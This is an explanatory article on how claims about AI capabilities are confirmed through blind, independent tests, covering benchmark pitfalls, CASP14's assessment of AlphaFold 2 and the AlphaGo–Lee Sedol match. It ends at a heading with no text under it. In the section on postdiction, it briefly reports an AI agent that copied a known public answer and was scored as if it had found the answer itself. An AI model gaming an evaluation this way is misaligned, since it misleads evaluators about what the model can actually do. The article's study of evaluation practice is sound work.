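# AI capability claims confirmed by blind, independent tests

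## What makes a test of an AI claim blind and independent?

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system achieves a stated result on a stated task under stated conditions. The developer, the company or group that built the system, usually makes the claim first and has an interest in a good result. Some claims have held up in a test that the developer neither wrote nor judged. The best-known cases are AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins in a 2020 experiment, AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and OpenAI's o3, which solved most of a set of unpublished puzzles from the ARC-AGI test in 2024. An outside evaluator is a person or body separate from the developer that runs or judges such a test.

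People usually measure and compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) likens benchmarks to standardized tests and presents computer scientist Moritz Hardt's view that they are fundamentally broken but fixable. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent practices for using benchmarks as only beginning to emerge.

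### The four parts of a claim

An invented example of a capability claim is "Heron 2, with no internet access and one attempt per question, correctly answers 83 of 100 questions from a university pharmacology exam." The system is Heron 2, the task is answering the 100 questions, the conditions are one attempt per question and no internet access, and the score is 83.

Without the conditions, a reader can't tell whether the developer let Heron 2 try each question five times and counted it as solved if any answer was right. Evaluators call this scoring rule pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If the system has a 30% chance of success on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The headline would be the same, even though the system gets a question wrong on 70% of its tries.

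A claim also needs to specify the task, the exact system and the score. Without the task, "83% in pharmacology" could refer to four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing earns about 25%. Without the exact system, "Heron" might be a large internal version that no customer can use. Without a score, "Heron 2 can answer pharmacology exams" would be true even if the system had answered only one question correctly.

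For current systems, the test conditions take the most space to describe. They include the harness, the software that sets a model's prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts during a test. The harness can matter as much as the model. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that the same model can look competent in one harness and helpless in another because the two let it see and do different things. The conditions also include test-time compute, the computing power a model uses to answer rather than to train. More of it generally raises scores, at a higher cost, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. According to *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), scores also depend on the computing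 environment, the checking program, the budget and even the state of the provider's servers.

Published results seldom include all this information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the run was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organizations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of the groups. Some of these gaps may come from different settings rather than error or exaggeration, but readers can't tell without knowing the settings.

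### How an honest-looking number misleads

A model may have trained on the test's tasks or answers, a problem called contamination. This can happen without bad intent, because developers collect training text from the web, where public benchmarks are posted. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare it to a student who has glimpsed the exam paper, so that the examiner can no longer tell from a perfect score what the student knows.

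Chance can also inflate a score. If a system has a 70% chance of answering each question on a 100-question test, its score will typically vary by four or five points either way between runs. A developer who runs the test twenty times and publishes only the best run will report, on average, 78 or 79. Readers could detect this if the developer reported an error margin and the number of runs, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that only 16% of the 445 language-model benchmarks it reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Evaluators can also inflate a score by adjusting prompts and settings on the questions they later use for the final result. The International Network counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes, and tells evaluators to tune on separate questions.

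The choice of task is harder to check, because every answer can be correct and the score can still mean less than it appears to. The degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure is called construct validity. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy because students take it without calculators. A high score therefore does not predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Their review also found that 12.3% of benchmarks took all their questions from datasets that happened to be available, and another 27% took some of their questions from such datasets.

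A person or program must also adjudicate, which means deciding by stated rules whether an answer, game or prediction counts as a success. A lenient judge accepts half-right answers, or a right result reached by a method the task ruled out. Judges can also be too strict. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports an audit of 150 failures by AI systems that operate a computer, and in 16 of them the checker had wrongly rejected good work.

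Finally, a person may be doing some of the work. The classic example is the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden in its cabinet. Subtler help is easier to overlook today. An engineer who rewords a question until the system interprets it correctly, or picks the best of its ten drafts, has contributed to the score, and whoever makes the claim should mention that.

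### Who is blind to what

A test is blind when a party who could bias the result lacks the information needed to do so. Calling a test blind is of little use without specifying which party lacks which information.

The most important kind of blinding for AI is to keep the developer from seeing the tasks before the test, so that it cannot train on them, tune prompts to them or pick the ones that suit the system. But if the system runs on the developer's own computers, a person there could in principle help answer questions during the test, and a generous judge can still inflate the scores.

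The judge may also not know whose answer they are judging. This matters much more when experts must weigh one imperfect answer against another than when the answer is a number that either matches or does not. Experts make such judgments in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, an experiment in which teams predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) explains that CASP's assessors receive predictions under group numbers, without knowing which team each number represents. Michael Levitt, an assessor in the second round, wrote that his strongest lesson was that "subjectivity is pervasive and affects us all". The research company Prolific takes the same precaution in its chatbot benchmark, which VentureBeat describes as a blind comparison of models by a representative sample of people.

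Another kind of blindness protects the developer. The evaluator does not see the model's internals, chiefly its weights, which are the numbers set during training that a rival could copy. This does not by itself make a score trustworthy, and it stops the evaluator from looking inside the model to explain a strange result. It also tends to require the evaluator to reveal the test questions to the developer. OpenMined points out in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (2026) that one side normally has to take the risk, because either the developer hands over its model or the evaluator sends the developer the questions.

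The phrase "double-blind" has two meanings in this field. In CASP, it means the predictors do not know the answers and the assessors do not know who made each prediction. Isaac and colleagues at Google DeepMind use it for a test in which the developer cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights. In the second kind of test, a judge could still know whose answers they are grading.

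### Who organises, who pays, who decides

A test is blind when the people involved lack information that could bias the result, and independent when the people running it have no stake in the result. A company's own staff can run a blind test by grading unlabelled answers, but that test isn't independent. A test run by a university with no ties to any company is independent, but it isn't blind if every developer has already seen the questions.

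A test is independently organised when someone other than the developer chooses the tasks, sets the conditions and runs it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a talk by Rumman Chowdhury, the head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, who criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A company may also do only one of these, either writing a test that outsiders mark or marking its own answers to an outsider's questions. Independent adjudication requires that the judges do not answer to the developer and that nobody can change the rules once the results are known. One safeguard is preregistration, in which evaluators write down and approve their methods before they start testing the model.

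Money is the least visible of these ties. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss audits of AI companies' safety and security, but their reasoning also applies to capability tests. They want lead auditors to hold no direct stake in the company, and payment not to depend on the findings. They consider the second rule too weak on its own, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring the next contract or continued access to the model. In other industries, letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems. Financial rules elsewhere treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies around 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI auditors may find it hard to stay under such a limit because there are so few leading AI companies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy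 Press, proposes that the companies pay into a common fund instead. This would make evaluators less dependent on any one company, though the money would still come from the industry being tested.

### Four designs

Evaluators have found several ways to put a developer in front of a problem without its answer.

In a prediction test, such as the protein structure prediction experiment CASP, the developer must submit an answer before anyone publishes the true one. The test is very hard to cheat when nobody knows the answer yet, because it can't leak. This is the case for some proteins in CASP, whose structures the laboratory has not finished determining when the predictions arrive. Prediction tests only work for questions that will soon have a clear answer.

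In a live match, an opponent creates new problems with each move. The rules of the game settle most questions of judging, and anyone can watch. AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol are the famous example. But a match is usually short, and it tests the system against one opponent in one week.

A hidden test set consists of unpublished benchmark tasks, so developers cannot train on them. An evaluator can use the same tasks on many systems and compare the scores directly. In July, NIST (2026) opened a programme called AI Technology Evaluation, in which outside groups supply unreleased data and NIST tests companies' models on it in a closed environment. Reusing a hidden set is risky because its tasks can leak a little each time someone runs them. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test used on o3, uses the term "semi-private set" for hidden tasks that could leak because it sends them to companies'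 servers during testing.

The last design is the newly written exam, such as a mathematics olympiad. The questions do not exist until shortly before the contest, so a model that finished training earlier cannot have seen them, although it may have seen similar ones. Each exam can serve as a fresh test only once, and the next year's will differ in difficulty, so scores from different years are hard to compare.

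A demonstration chosen by the developer is neither blind nor independent. The developer knows the task, has usually seen the result before deciding to show it, and need not mention failed attempts. If a system succeeds one time in ten, the developer can repeat the task until it succeeds and show only a film of that attempt. The film can establish that the system did the task once, provided nobody helped, but it can't establish a success rate because it leaves out the number of attempts. This is true even when outsiders can check the result. A mathematical proof that passes a computer proof checker is correct regardless of how it was chosen for release, but it doesn't show how many other problems the system failed to solve.

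### Postdiction and the first blind experiment

Protein scientists met this problem decades before chatbot makers did. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its sequence is much easier to find out than its shape. In the early 1990s, new computing methods created an impression of rapid, often decisive progress in predicting shape from sequence. Lupas and colleagues recall that practical use of the methods did not bear this out. Some of the successes might have been "postdiction", the prediction of structures that the predictors already knew. This could happen without dishonesty, since a researcher who adjusts a method until it reproduces a known shape learns little about whether it can predict an unknown one.

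The same thing happens with AI agents. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability? (2026)* describes a task to find the smallest sorting network for 16 inputs, which is the shortest fixed list of compare-and-swap steps that puts any 16 numbers in order. The agent wrote out a 60-step solution that was already public and received full marks, as though it had searched for the solution itself.

Biologists made their test blind by collecting predictions before the protein structures were published. Ahead of the first experiment, John Moult appealed to laboratories in *Blindfold predictions* for the sequences of proteins whose structures were nearly complete but unpublished, so that modellers could deposit predictions first. A trial request to 12 laboratories had produced six candidates. Moult, Pedersen and colleagues (1995) described the 1994 experiment in *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein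 Structure Prediction Methods*. They obtained information on 33 proteins, set a deadline for each, and received predictions for 24 of them from 35 teams. Three independent groups of assessors then had a month to compare the predictions with the structures.

Lupas and colleagues call the predictions in the first round of CASP essentially random for proteins with no known relative to copy from. The organisers warned against using the results to condemn or praise any one group, since some teams had predicted very few proteins and four researchers they regarded as key in the hardest category had submitted nothing. They also concluded that anyone who claims an algorithm can predict should have to demonstrate it in this way. CASP has taken place every two years since, and AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth round.

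## How did CASP14 rule out error and cheating in AlphaFold 2's result?

DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, the 2020 round of CASP. The program's predictions were so close to the structures laboratories had found by experiment that some people involved in the test suspected fraud. The result can be trusted only if the scoring was sound and the team didn't have the answers. CASP's ordinary rules provide much of the evidence for this, and a protein whose structure nobody had managed to solve adds to it.

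### From secret structure to score

CASP depends on laboratories keeping new structures secret for a few months. Most use X-ray crystallography, which locates atoms from the way a crystal scatters X-rays. Others use cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which usually measures them in solution. For CASP14, 39 laboratory groups in 15 countries offered 65 proteins and protein complexes, according to *Target highlights in CASP14* (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021). The organisers sent them all out for prediction but later cancelled eight because the laboratories had not solved the structures in time.

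Teams usually had three weeks to submit predictions after the organisers released a target's sequence. Automatic servers, which make predictions without human help, had 72 hours. A team could submit up to five models of each target. To keep the test blind, CASP's call for targets for the 2026 round requires laboratories to keep their data out of papers, preprints, conference material and the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, until the prediction period ends.

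Outside assessors then compared the predictions with the structures, knowing DeepMind only as group 427. CASP's rules also forbid assessors to compete in the part of the experiment they judge (CASP, 2026). Afterwards, CASP publishes all the models and analyses online, so other researchers can recalculate the scores.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that 97 research groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods in the 2020 round and submitted over 67,000 predictions in six categories. Laboratories delivered 52 structures in time for the assessment, and the organisers divided them into 96 evaluation units. A unit is often a domain, a compact part of a protein that folds more or less on its own.

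DeepMind had no say in which proteins CASP chose as targets. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out that a random recent structure from the Protein Data Bank would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets.

### How GDT_TS works

CASP's main measure of accuracy is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and compares the position of one carbon atom, the alpha carbon, in each amino acid. It works out what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their proper place, and takes the mean of the four percentages:

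GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring alpha carbons in a protein chain are about 3.8 ångströms apart. If 60% of a model's alpha carbons are within 1 ångström of their experimentally determined positions, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8, its score is (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75.

The four percentages overlap, so an atom that is half an ångström out of place counts towards all of them, while one that is 3 ångströms out counts towards two. An atom more than 8 ångströms out adds nothing to the score. A loose tail pointing in the wrong direction therefore lowers a model's score only by the tail's share of the chain. If the score were an average distance, the same tail could ruin the score of an otherwise good model.

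Lupas and colleagues, who were among the CASP14 assessors, give a rough guide to the scale. A score around 20 is close to random, around 50 means that the overall fold is right, and above 80 the details are increasingly right too. They put experimental accuracy at 95, whereas Kryshtafovych and colleagues, the organisers, treat anything above 90 as competitive with experiment. A score of 100 is very unlikely because the laboratory structures also contain errors.

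### The scores

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, DeepMind's own account of the experiment, that it scored above 70 on 87 of 92 domains and above 90 on 58. Both counts use the best of five models for each domain, which could inflate the results of a system that makes widely varying guesses. This made little difference here, since the mean score was 88.01 for the models that DeepMind ranked first and 88.81 for the best of each five.

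CASP also ranks groups by z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a group's result on one domain is above or below the average of all groups. In *TS Analysis*, CASP's official ranking table, AlphaFold 2's z-scores over the 92 domains add up to 244.0, or an average of 2.65 per domain. The next group, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, has a total of 90.8, or 0.99 per domain. The table also gives a total that counts every negative z-score as zero. AlphaFold 2's total is the same in both cases, so it wasn't below average on any domain.

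Z-scores only compare the entrants with one another, so a group could lead a weak field by a wide margin. The GDT_TS values are the evidence that the predictions were good in themselves. The field was also not weak. Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann (2020), in *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14*, attributed most of the round's progress to one group but found a significant improvement among the others. The automatic servers of 2020 did about as well as the best entries of any kind in 2018, when the first version of AlphaFold led. Even so, other groups beat AlphaFold 2's GDT_TS on only four targets.

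Recognising relatives of proteins seen in training would not have helped AlphaFold 2 much on the hardest targets, which had no detectable resemblance to any known structure. About 30% of these targets still had a best model that scored above 90, and 75% had one that scored 80 or higher. The second-best models for the hardest targets scored below 60, according to Lupas and colleagues.

### A protein that nobody could copy

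In August 2020, while the experiment was still under way, the organisers and assessors met online and discussed the strange results of group 427, whose identity they did not yet know. Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

Lupas and colleagues responded by offering a protein from their own research, Af1503, a receptor in the cell membrane of a heat-loving microbe. They had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure. The organisers released it as target T1100. Lupas, in *Archaeal Transmembrane Receptor Af1503*, told the CASP14 conference that his laboratory had X-ray data at a resolution of 3.5 ångströms by 2010 but lacked the phases.

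X-rays scattered by a crystal produce a pattern of spots. A detector records the brightness of each spot but not the phase, which describes how the peaks and troughs of one scattered wave line up with those of the others. Researchers need both to calculate where the atoms are. One solution is molecular replacement, which uses approximate phases from a model of a similar structure. A program turns and shifts the model until the scattering it would produce fits the measured spots. The model's phases then give a first map of the atoms, which the researchers refine. The method fails if the model is too inaccurate. Lupas's laboratory had already tried it, and had also determined parts of the protein separately by NMR, but still hadn't solved the structure.

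His colleague Marcus Hartmann easily solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's models. The model shown at the conference scored 81.67 against the finished structure, and the best from any other group scored about 55. Twelve of the 20 highest-ranking groups had submitted output from the same public server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, sometimes with small changes. These models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to help solve the structure.

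Nobody could have cheated by copying the structure of Af1503, because no laboratory had determined it. Someone who broke into the computers of the laboratory studying the protein would have found X-ray data that specialists had been unable to interpret, and would have needed an accurate model to interpret it. The score of 81.67 is less independent than the others, since the researchers used AlphaFold 2's model to determine the structure against which CASP then scored that model. The stronger evidence is that the model let the researchers interpret data collected ten years earlier, which DeepMind could not have influenced.

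T1100 showed that group 427 could produce an accurate model without an answer to copy. This removes most of the reason to suspect that other structures leaked, though it doesn't prove that none did. Another such case was target T1058, a membrane protein that Henning Tidow of the University of Hamburg couldn't solve until the organisers sent him the leading group's model. None of the server models he tried had worked. His message appears in *Excited experimentalists session*, a set of CASP conference slides. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* confirms that no laboratory had previously solved a CASP target with the help of submitted models.

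Earlier in 2020, CASP's participants had also modelled ten proteins of the COVID-19 virus whose structures were unknown. Laboratories later solved two of them, and the AlphaFold group's models were by far the most accurate. Without those laboratory structures, the best predictions would have gone largely unnoticed. CASP had collected ratings from programs that estimate a model's accuracy without knowing the true structure, and only one of these programs had ranked an AlphaFold model first, for one protein.

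### The experimentalists' suspicions

Some of the scientists who supplied targets had the same thought as Grishin. Cedric Govaerts, of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, supplied target T1024, a transporter he had studied for about ten years. Transporters are proteins that move substances across a cell membrane. In December 2020 he told a mailing list for crystallographers that the organisers had sent him the best model less than a month after he gave them the sequence. The model came as two halves, which matched his structure to within 0.7 and 0.6 ångströms on average. He and his colleagues had at one point suspected fraud, because they had sent their coordinates over the internet several times. The organisers told him that group 427 had matched other targets just as closely, so there was no reason to suspect wrongdoing.

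Mark van Raaij, of Spain's National Centre for Biotechnology, replied that he had also wondered, mostly as a joke, whether DeepMind could see structures sent through Gmail, which has the same parent company.

The organisers' answer to Govaerts is weak on its own, because a large leak would produce close matches on many targets, just as an honest breakthrough would. But such a leak would have had to involve dozens of laboratories in 15 countries, and it could not explain T1100.

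DeepMind's predictions for Govaerts's own target also make theft seem unlikely. His transporter switches between a form that opens towards the inside of the cell and one that opens towards the outside. The crystal contained the outward-open form, but DeepMind's first-ranked model of the whole protein showed the inward-open form, and DeepMind ranked the best-fitting model third. A team that already had the answer would presumably have ranked the correct form first.

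In other cases the predictions exposed mistakes in the laboratory structures that a copy would have repeated. Osnat Herzberg of the University of Maryland found that her structure of target T1070 differed from a submitted model in the geometry of one amino acid, and that the model was right. Her correction, together with another adjustment, shifted 20 consecutive amino acids by two positions along the chain. AlphaFold 2 had scored very badly on T1029, one of three structures determined by NMR. Other researchers rechecked the measurements and found that its model fitted them better than the official structure did. Their revised structure matches the model with a score of 89, but they used the model to guide the revision, so this is weaker evidence than an ordinary CASP score.

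### Help from DeepMind's staff

CASP's rules kept the answers from DeepMind but did not separate the program's work from that of its developers. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the "human" category, in which people may inspect and change predictions before the deadline, and submitted nothing as a server. It therefore had three weeks for each target instead of 72 hours, although the program usually needed less than a day. Researchers took turns, one each week, running the system and checking its output.

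Jumper and colleagues say that almost all the predictions went in without any manual change. They describe substantial interventions on three targets:

- On T1024, Govaerts's transporter, all five of the program's models showed nearly the same form. The staff knew that such proteins have two. They cut down the set of related sequences that the program receives as input and gave it known structures of the other form to follow, until it produced that form as well. This yielded the third-ranked model, which was the best submitted by any group.
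- T1044 was an RNA polymerase, an enzyme that copies genes, with a chain of 2,180 amino acids. CASP had also issued it as nine shorter targets. The program did poorly on some of the pieces, and parts of the chain came out unfolded when it predicted the whole. The staff predicted pieces using information from the full sequence, then fed several of them back in as templates for the whole chain. The average score of the pieces rose from 67.4 to 85.4.
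- T1064 was a protein of the COVID-19 virus with few known relatives. The staff added sequences from other databases, built an experimental version of the program that produces more varied predictions, and ranked the results mainly by the program's own estimate of its accuracy. They also checked the models against published evidence about the protein's structure.

DeepMind also changed the system during the experiment. AlphaFold 2 had trouble with T1044 because it had trained on stretches of only 256 amino acids. The staff fixed the problem by training it further on stretches of 384, and used the new version for several later targets. The CASP14 result was therefore produced by a team using more than one version of AlphaFold 2.

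Jumper and colleagues measured the effect of the manual interventions by comparing the submitted predictions with those of the automated system as it stood when CASP released each target. The interventions had raised the average score of the first-ranked models by 1.14 points. The staff then ran every target through the automated system as it stood at the end of the experiment, and the advantage of the manual work shrank to 0.01 points. DeepMind concluded that the program could now reach the same accuracy by itself.

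Even the larger figure is tiny compared with AlphaFold 2's lead over the other groups, so human help can't explain the result. The second comparison deserves more caution because DeepMind ran it itself, did not share the predictions it had not submitted, and had improved the system in response to one of the targets used in the comparison. Blind evidence from outside DeepMind came at CASP16 in 2024, when an automatic server called ColabFold ran AlphaFold 2 on new targets without human help. Its median score for single proteins was about the same as the best entry's, though it failed badly on more targets.

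Outsiders could do this because DeepMind had released its code, though only after some time. At the CASP14 conference, the company gave less detail about its method than CASP expects of speakers, which caused controversy. It published a full description in 2021. The delay did not affect the scores, but until then other scientists could confirm only that the method worked and had to guess at much of how it worked.

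### What the assessors did not claim

The organisers concluded that AlphaFold 2 had solved the problem of computing a structure from a sequence "at least for single, ordered, proteins". An ordered protein settles into a definite shape. Lupas and colleagues added the condition that the program has access to databases of known sequences and structures. They called the advance astounding but denied that it was the last step towards solving the protein folding problem.

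Most proteins work together with other molecules, and progress in predicting the structures of these complexes was small in 2020. One target was a chickenpox virus protein with antibody fragments attached. The laboratory most wanted to see how the fragments bound to the viral protein, but none of the teams that modelled the complex placed them correctly. Alexander and colleagues note that the best models still had high overall scores, because the viral protein is much larger than the fragments and the teams had modelled it well. One of AlphaFold 2's worst results, a score of about 50, was for a part of a bacterial flagellum whose shape depends heavily on the parts around it. CASP had not told the teams how the parts fit together.

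The assessors also left out movement. A protein may change shape when it binds to something or when conditions change, and a single predicted structure does not capture this. AlphaFold 2 also did not simulate the path by which a chain folds. Some scientists held that a solution to the folding problem has to include that path, an idea that goes back to a 1968 argument that a protein has far too many possible shapes to find the right one without a specific route. Kryshtafovych and colleagues disagreed, calling the argument fallacious because a protein's energy falls as it folds and this gives it enough guidance. The dispute is mostly about what "the protein folding problem" means. CASP14 tested the narrower claim that AlphaFold 2 could predict the final shape, and the results supported it.

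### Later rounds and wider use

For CASP15, the 2022 round that followed AlphaFold 2's result, the organisers dropped three categories, including the prediction of which amino acids touch each other, and added four. *New prediction categories in CASP15* lists the additions as RNA structures, complexes of proteins with small molecules, the accuracy of predicted assemblies, and sets of alternative shapes.

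Predictions of protein complexes improved enormously in CASP15, and the organisers credit methods based on AlphaFold. However, *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server* reports that a baseline entry made with the standard form of AlphaFold2-Multimer, a version trained on complexes, came 31st, with a summed z-score of 12.3 against the winner's 35.4. One successful team generated a very large number of models with AlphaFold while varying the program's inputs and settings.

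CASP16 confirmed the 2020 result for single proteins. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found almost no gain in accuracy since 2022. They think most predictions already agree with experiment as closely as experimental error allows. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, at least one team predicted the correct overall fold for every target. Low scores came mainly from very large proteins.

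Results in the other categories were weaker. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* calls complexes an unsolved challenge because even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of them to high accuracy. Predictions of how strongly a drug-like molecule binds to a protein were poor, and did not improve when the organisers gave the teams the true structures. For RNA, some researchers had claimed that deep learning, the kind of AI behind AlphaFold, had solved the problem. CASP's blind test, which had supported DeepMind's claim, did not bear this out. CASP reports that deep learning methods usually did no better than older ones, and that both failed badly when there was no related structure to start from.

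AlphaFold has become a standard tool. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) credits it with speeding up molecular research. A large majority of the methods at CASP16 used some version of it, and computed structures helped an assessor suggest corrections to three experimental structures. Newer systems have added to the catalogue of predicted structures. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas made with one of them, ESMFold2. The size of such an atlas is little evidence of its accuracy, because most of its entries have no laboratory structure to check them against.

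DeepMind has also developed closer ties to CASP. John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, sits on the scientific advisory board for the 2026 round. According to a forum post by boboviz (2025), the news site STAT reported that the company made a one-time gift to keep CASP running for about 12 months. Both ties would matter if DeepMind entered a new system, but neither affects the 2020 result, for which the US National Institutes of Health had funded the prediction centre.

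For CASP17, held in 2026, the organisers looked for proteins that current programs get wrong. As a rule of thumb, they told laboratories that a target was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, could model it well. They especially wanted antibodies bound to their targets, RNA, very large assemblies and proteins with few known relatives. The first results came out around the conference in Rome at the end of November. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, states that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their models. The news came from the supercomputing centre, which is half of the winning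 team, and it gives only rankings, not how close the winning models of immune complexes came to the laboratory structures.

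## What did the AlphaGo match against Lee Sedol prove?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 international titles, and won four. DeepMind also organised the match, whereas outsiders ran and scored the test of AlphaFold 2. The result is still credible, mostly because an organiser has few ways to influence a public game of Go. However, five games are too few to establish how much stronger than Lee the program was.

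### The terms and who set them

Google DeepMind (2016) announced the match details on 22 February, 16 days before the first game. The match would take place at the Four Seasons Hotel in Seoul on 9, 10, 12, 13 and 15 March. The games would follow Chinese rules, with no handicap and 7.5 extra points for White, who moves second. Each player would have two hours per game and then three overtime periods of 60 seconds, losing a period only by taking longer than 60 seconds over a move. The winner would get $1 million, which DeepMind promised to give to charity if AlphaGo won. DeepMind would stream the games on YouTube, and television channels in Korea, China and Japan would broadcast them.

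In *8 years later*, Lee recalls that Google invited him and that he expected to win easily. Google also provided the prize and the computers. Aja Huang, a DeepMind employee, sat opposite Lee and placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. The Korea Baduk Association, South Korea's professional body for Go, had a smaller role. *Google AI vs. Human* (2016), a notice from CBMM, a research centre at MIT, describes the press briefing on the terms as held jointly by Google and the association.

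The referee was not an outsider either. *Go champ recalls defeat at hands of 'calm' computer* (2016), a report by the news agency AFP, identifies him as Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost to AlphaGo in October 2015. He had since advised the AlphaGo team and was obliged not to discuss the program's style of play. Google DeepMind hosted the match and was not an outside evaluator.

The company expected to be asked whether it had set the rules to favour AlphaGo, and included the question in its press notes. According to HanCinema's *Baduk Champ to Face Off Against Proto-Artificial Intelligence*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that the program had trained on Chinese rules for 18 months and could not switch quickly. Chinese rules did suit AlphaGo, but they made little difference. They give White 7.5 points, where Korean tournaments usually give 6.5, and only the last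 game, which Lee resigned when he was about 2.5 points behind, was close enough for a single point to matter.

Lee had a bigger disadvantage in studying his opponent. DeepMind could study the games he had played since turning professional in 1996, while Lee had only the published games against Fan, which an older version of AlphaGo had played five months earlier.

### The forecasts and the result

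Before AlphaGo, Go programs had a poor record against professionals. Diamond's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016), a supplement to the British Go Journal, reports that a Taiwanese foundation offered over $1 million for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. The offer ended after 2001, and nobody won the prize. In October 2015, the month AlphaGo beat Fan, a leading program called Zen lost 3–1 to the German amateur champion.

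Most professionals expected Lee to win, including Ke Jie, the top-ranked player at the time. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, thought Lee would easily beat the October version of AlphaGo but warned that nobody knew how much it had improved since. Chris Maddison, a doctoral student who contributed to AlphaGo, said in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that professionals had estimated its chances at 5 to 10% per game. DeepMind's own estimate, given in its press notes, was 50:50. Lee first predicted that he would win by at least 4–1, but on the eve of the match he said the margin might be smaller.

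AlphaGo won the first three games, which decided the match, but the players completed the last two as planned. Lee won the fourth and AlphaGo the fifth. All five games ended by resignation.

Lee's 78th move was the turning point of the fourth game. AlphaGo uses one neural network, trained to imitate human experts, to suggest moves worth exploring. It then searches through ways the game could continue, and a second network estimates the chance of winning from the positions the search reaches. According to Maddison, AlphaGo had given move 78 a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being played. This kind of search explores such unlikely moves very little, which may be why the program had no good reply ready. According to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), it made a mistake on the next move. It later played some strange moves that lost more points, and resigned after move 180. Maddison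 cautioned that it was hard to tell exactly which weakness had led to the defeat.

### What viewers could see for themselves

The referee had little to decide. A move in Go is either legal or not, and every game ended in resignation, so nobody had to count points. A biased referee could have caused trouble over the clock or a disputed move, but the audience would have noticed. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) reports that almost 100,000 people were watching the first game on YouTube at its peak, and Maddison's interview puts the game's Chinese audience at over 60 million.

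Lee also had a strong financial incentive to make the test hard. He earned $150,000 for taking part and $20,000 for each win, so five wins and the main prize would have brought him $1.25 million. With his one win, he received $170,000. DeepMind could not know in advance what he would play.

DeepMind had fixed the dates and the number of games in advance, so it could not choose which results to show, and it lost the fourth game on live television. It still had some control over the conditions. The rules called for colours to be chosen at random in the fifth game, but Lee asked to play Black and Hassabis agreed. The change was harmless because Lee wanted it, but it would have been better for an outside organiser to decide.

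Finally, anyone can download a record of every game from the British Go Association and replay the moves, so strong players can look for signs that Lee lost on purpose. One member of the Go forum Life In 19x19 suggested that Google might have paid Lee to play slightly below his best, and claimed that Lee could have won the first and fifth games fairly easily. Another replied that this was hard to justify by Go theory. People can't tell from the record what Lee was thinking, but they can use it to argue about particular moves.

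### What they had to take on trust

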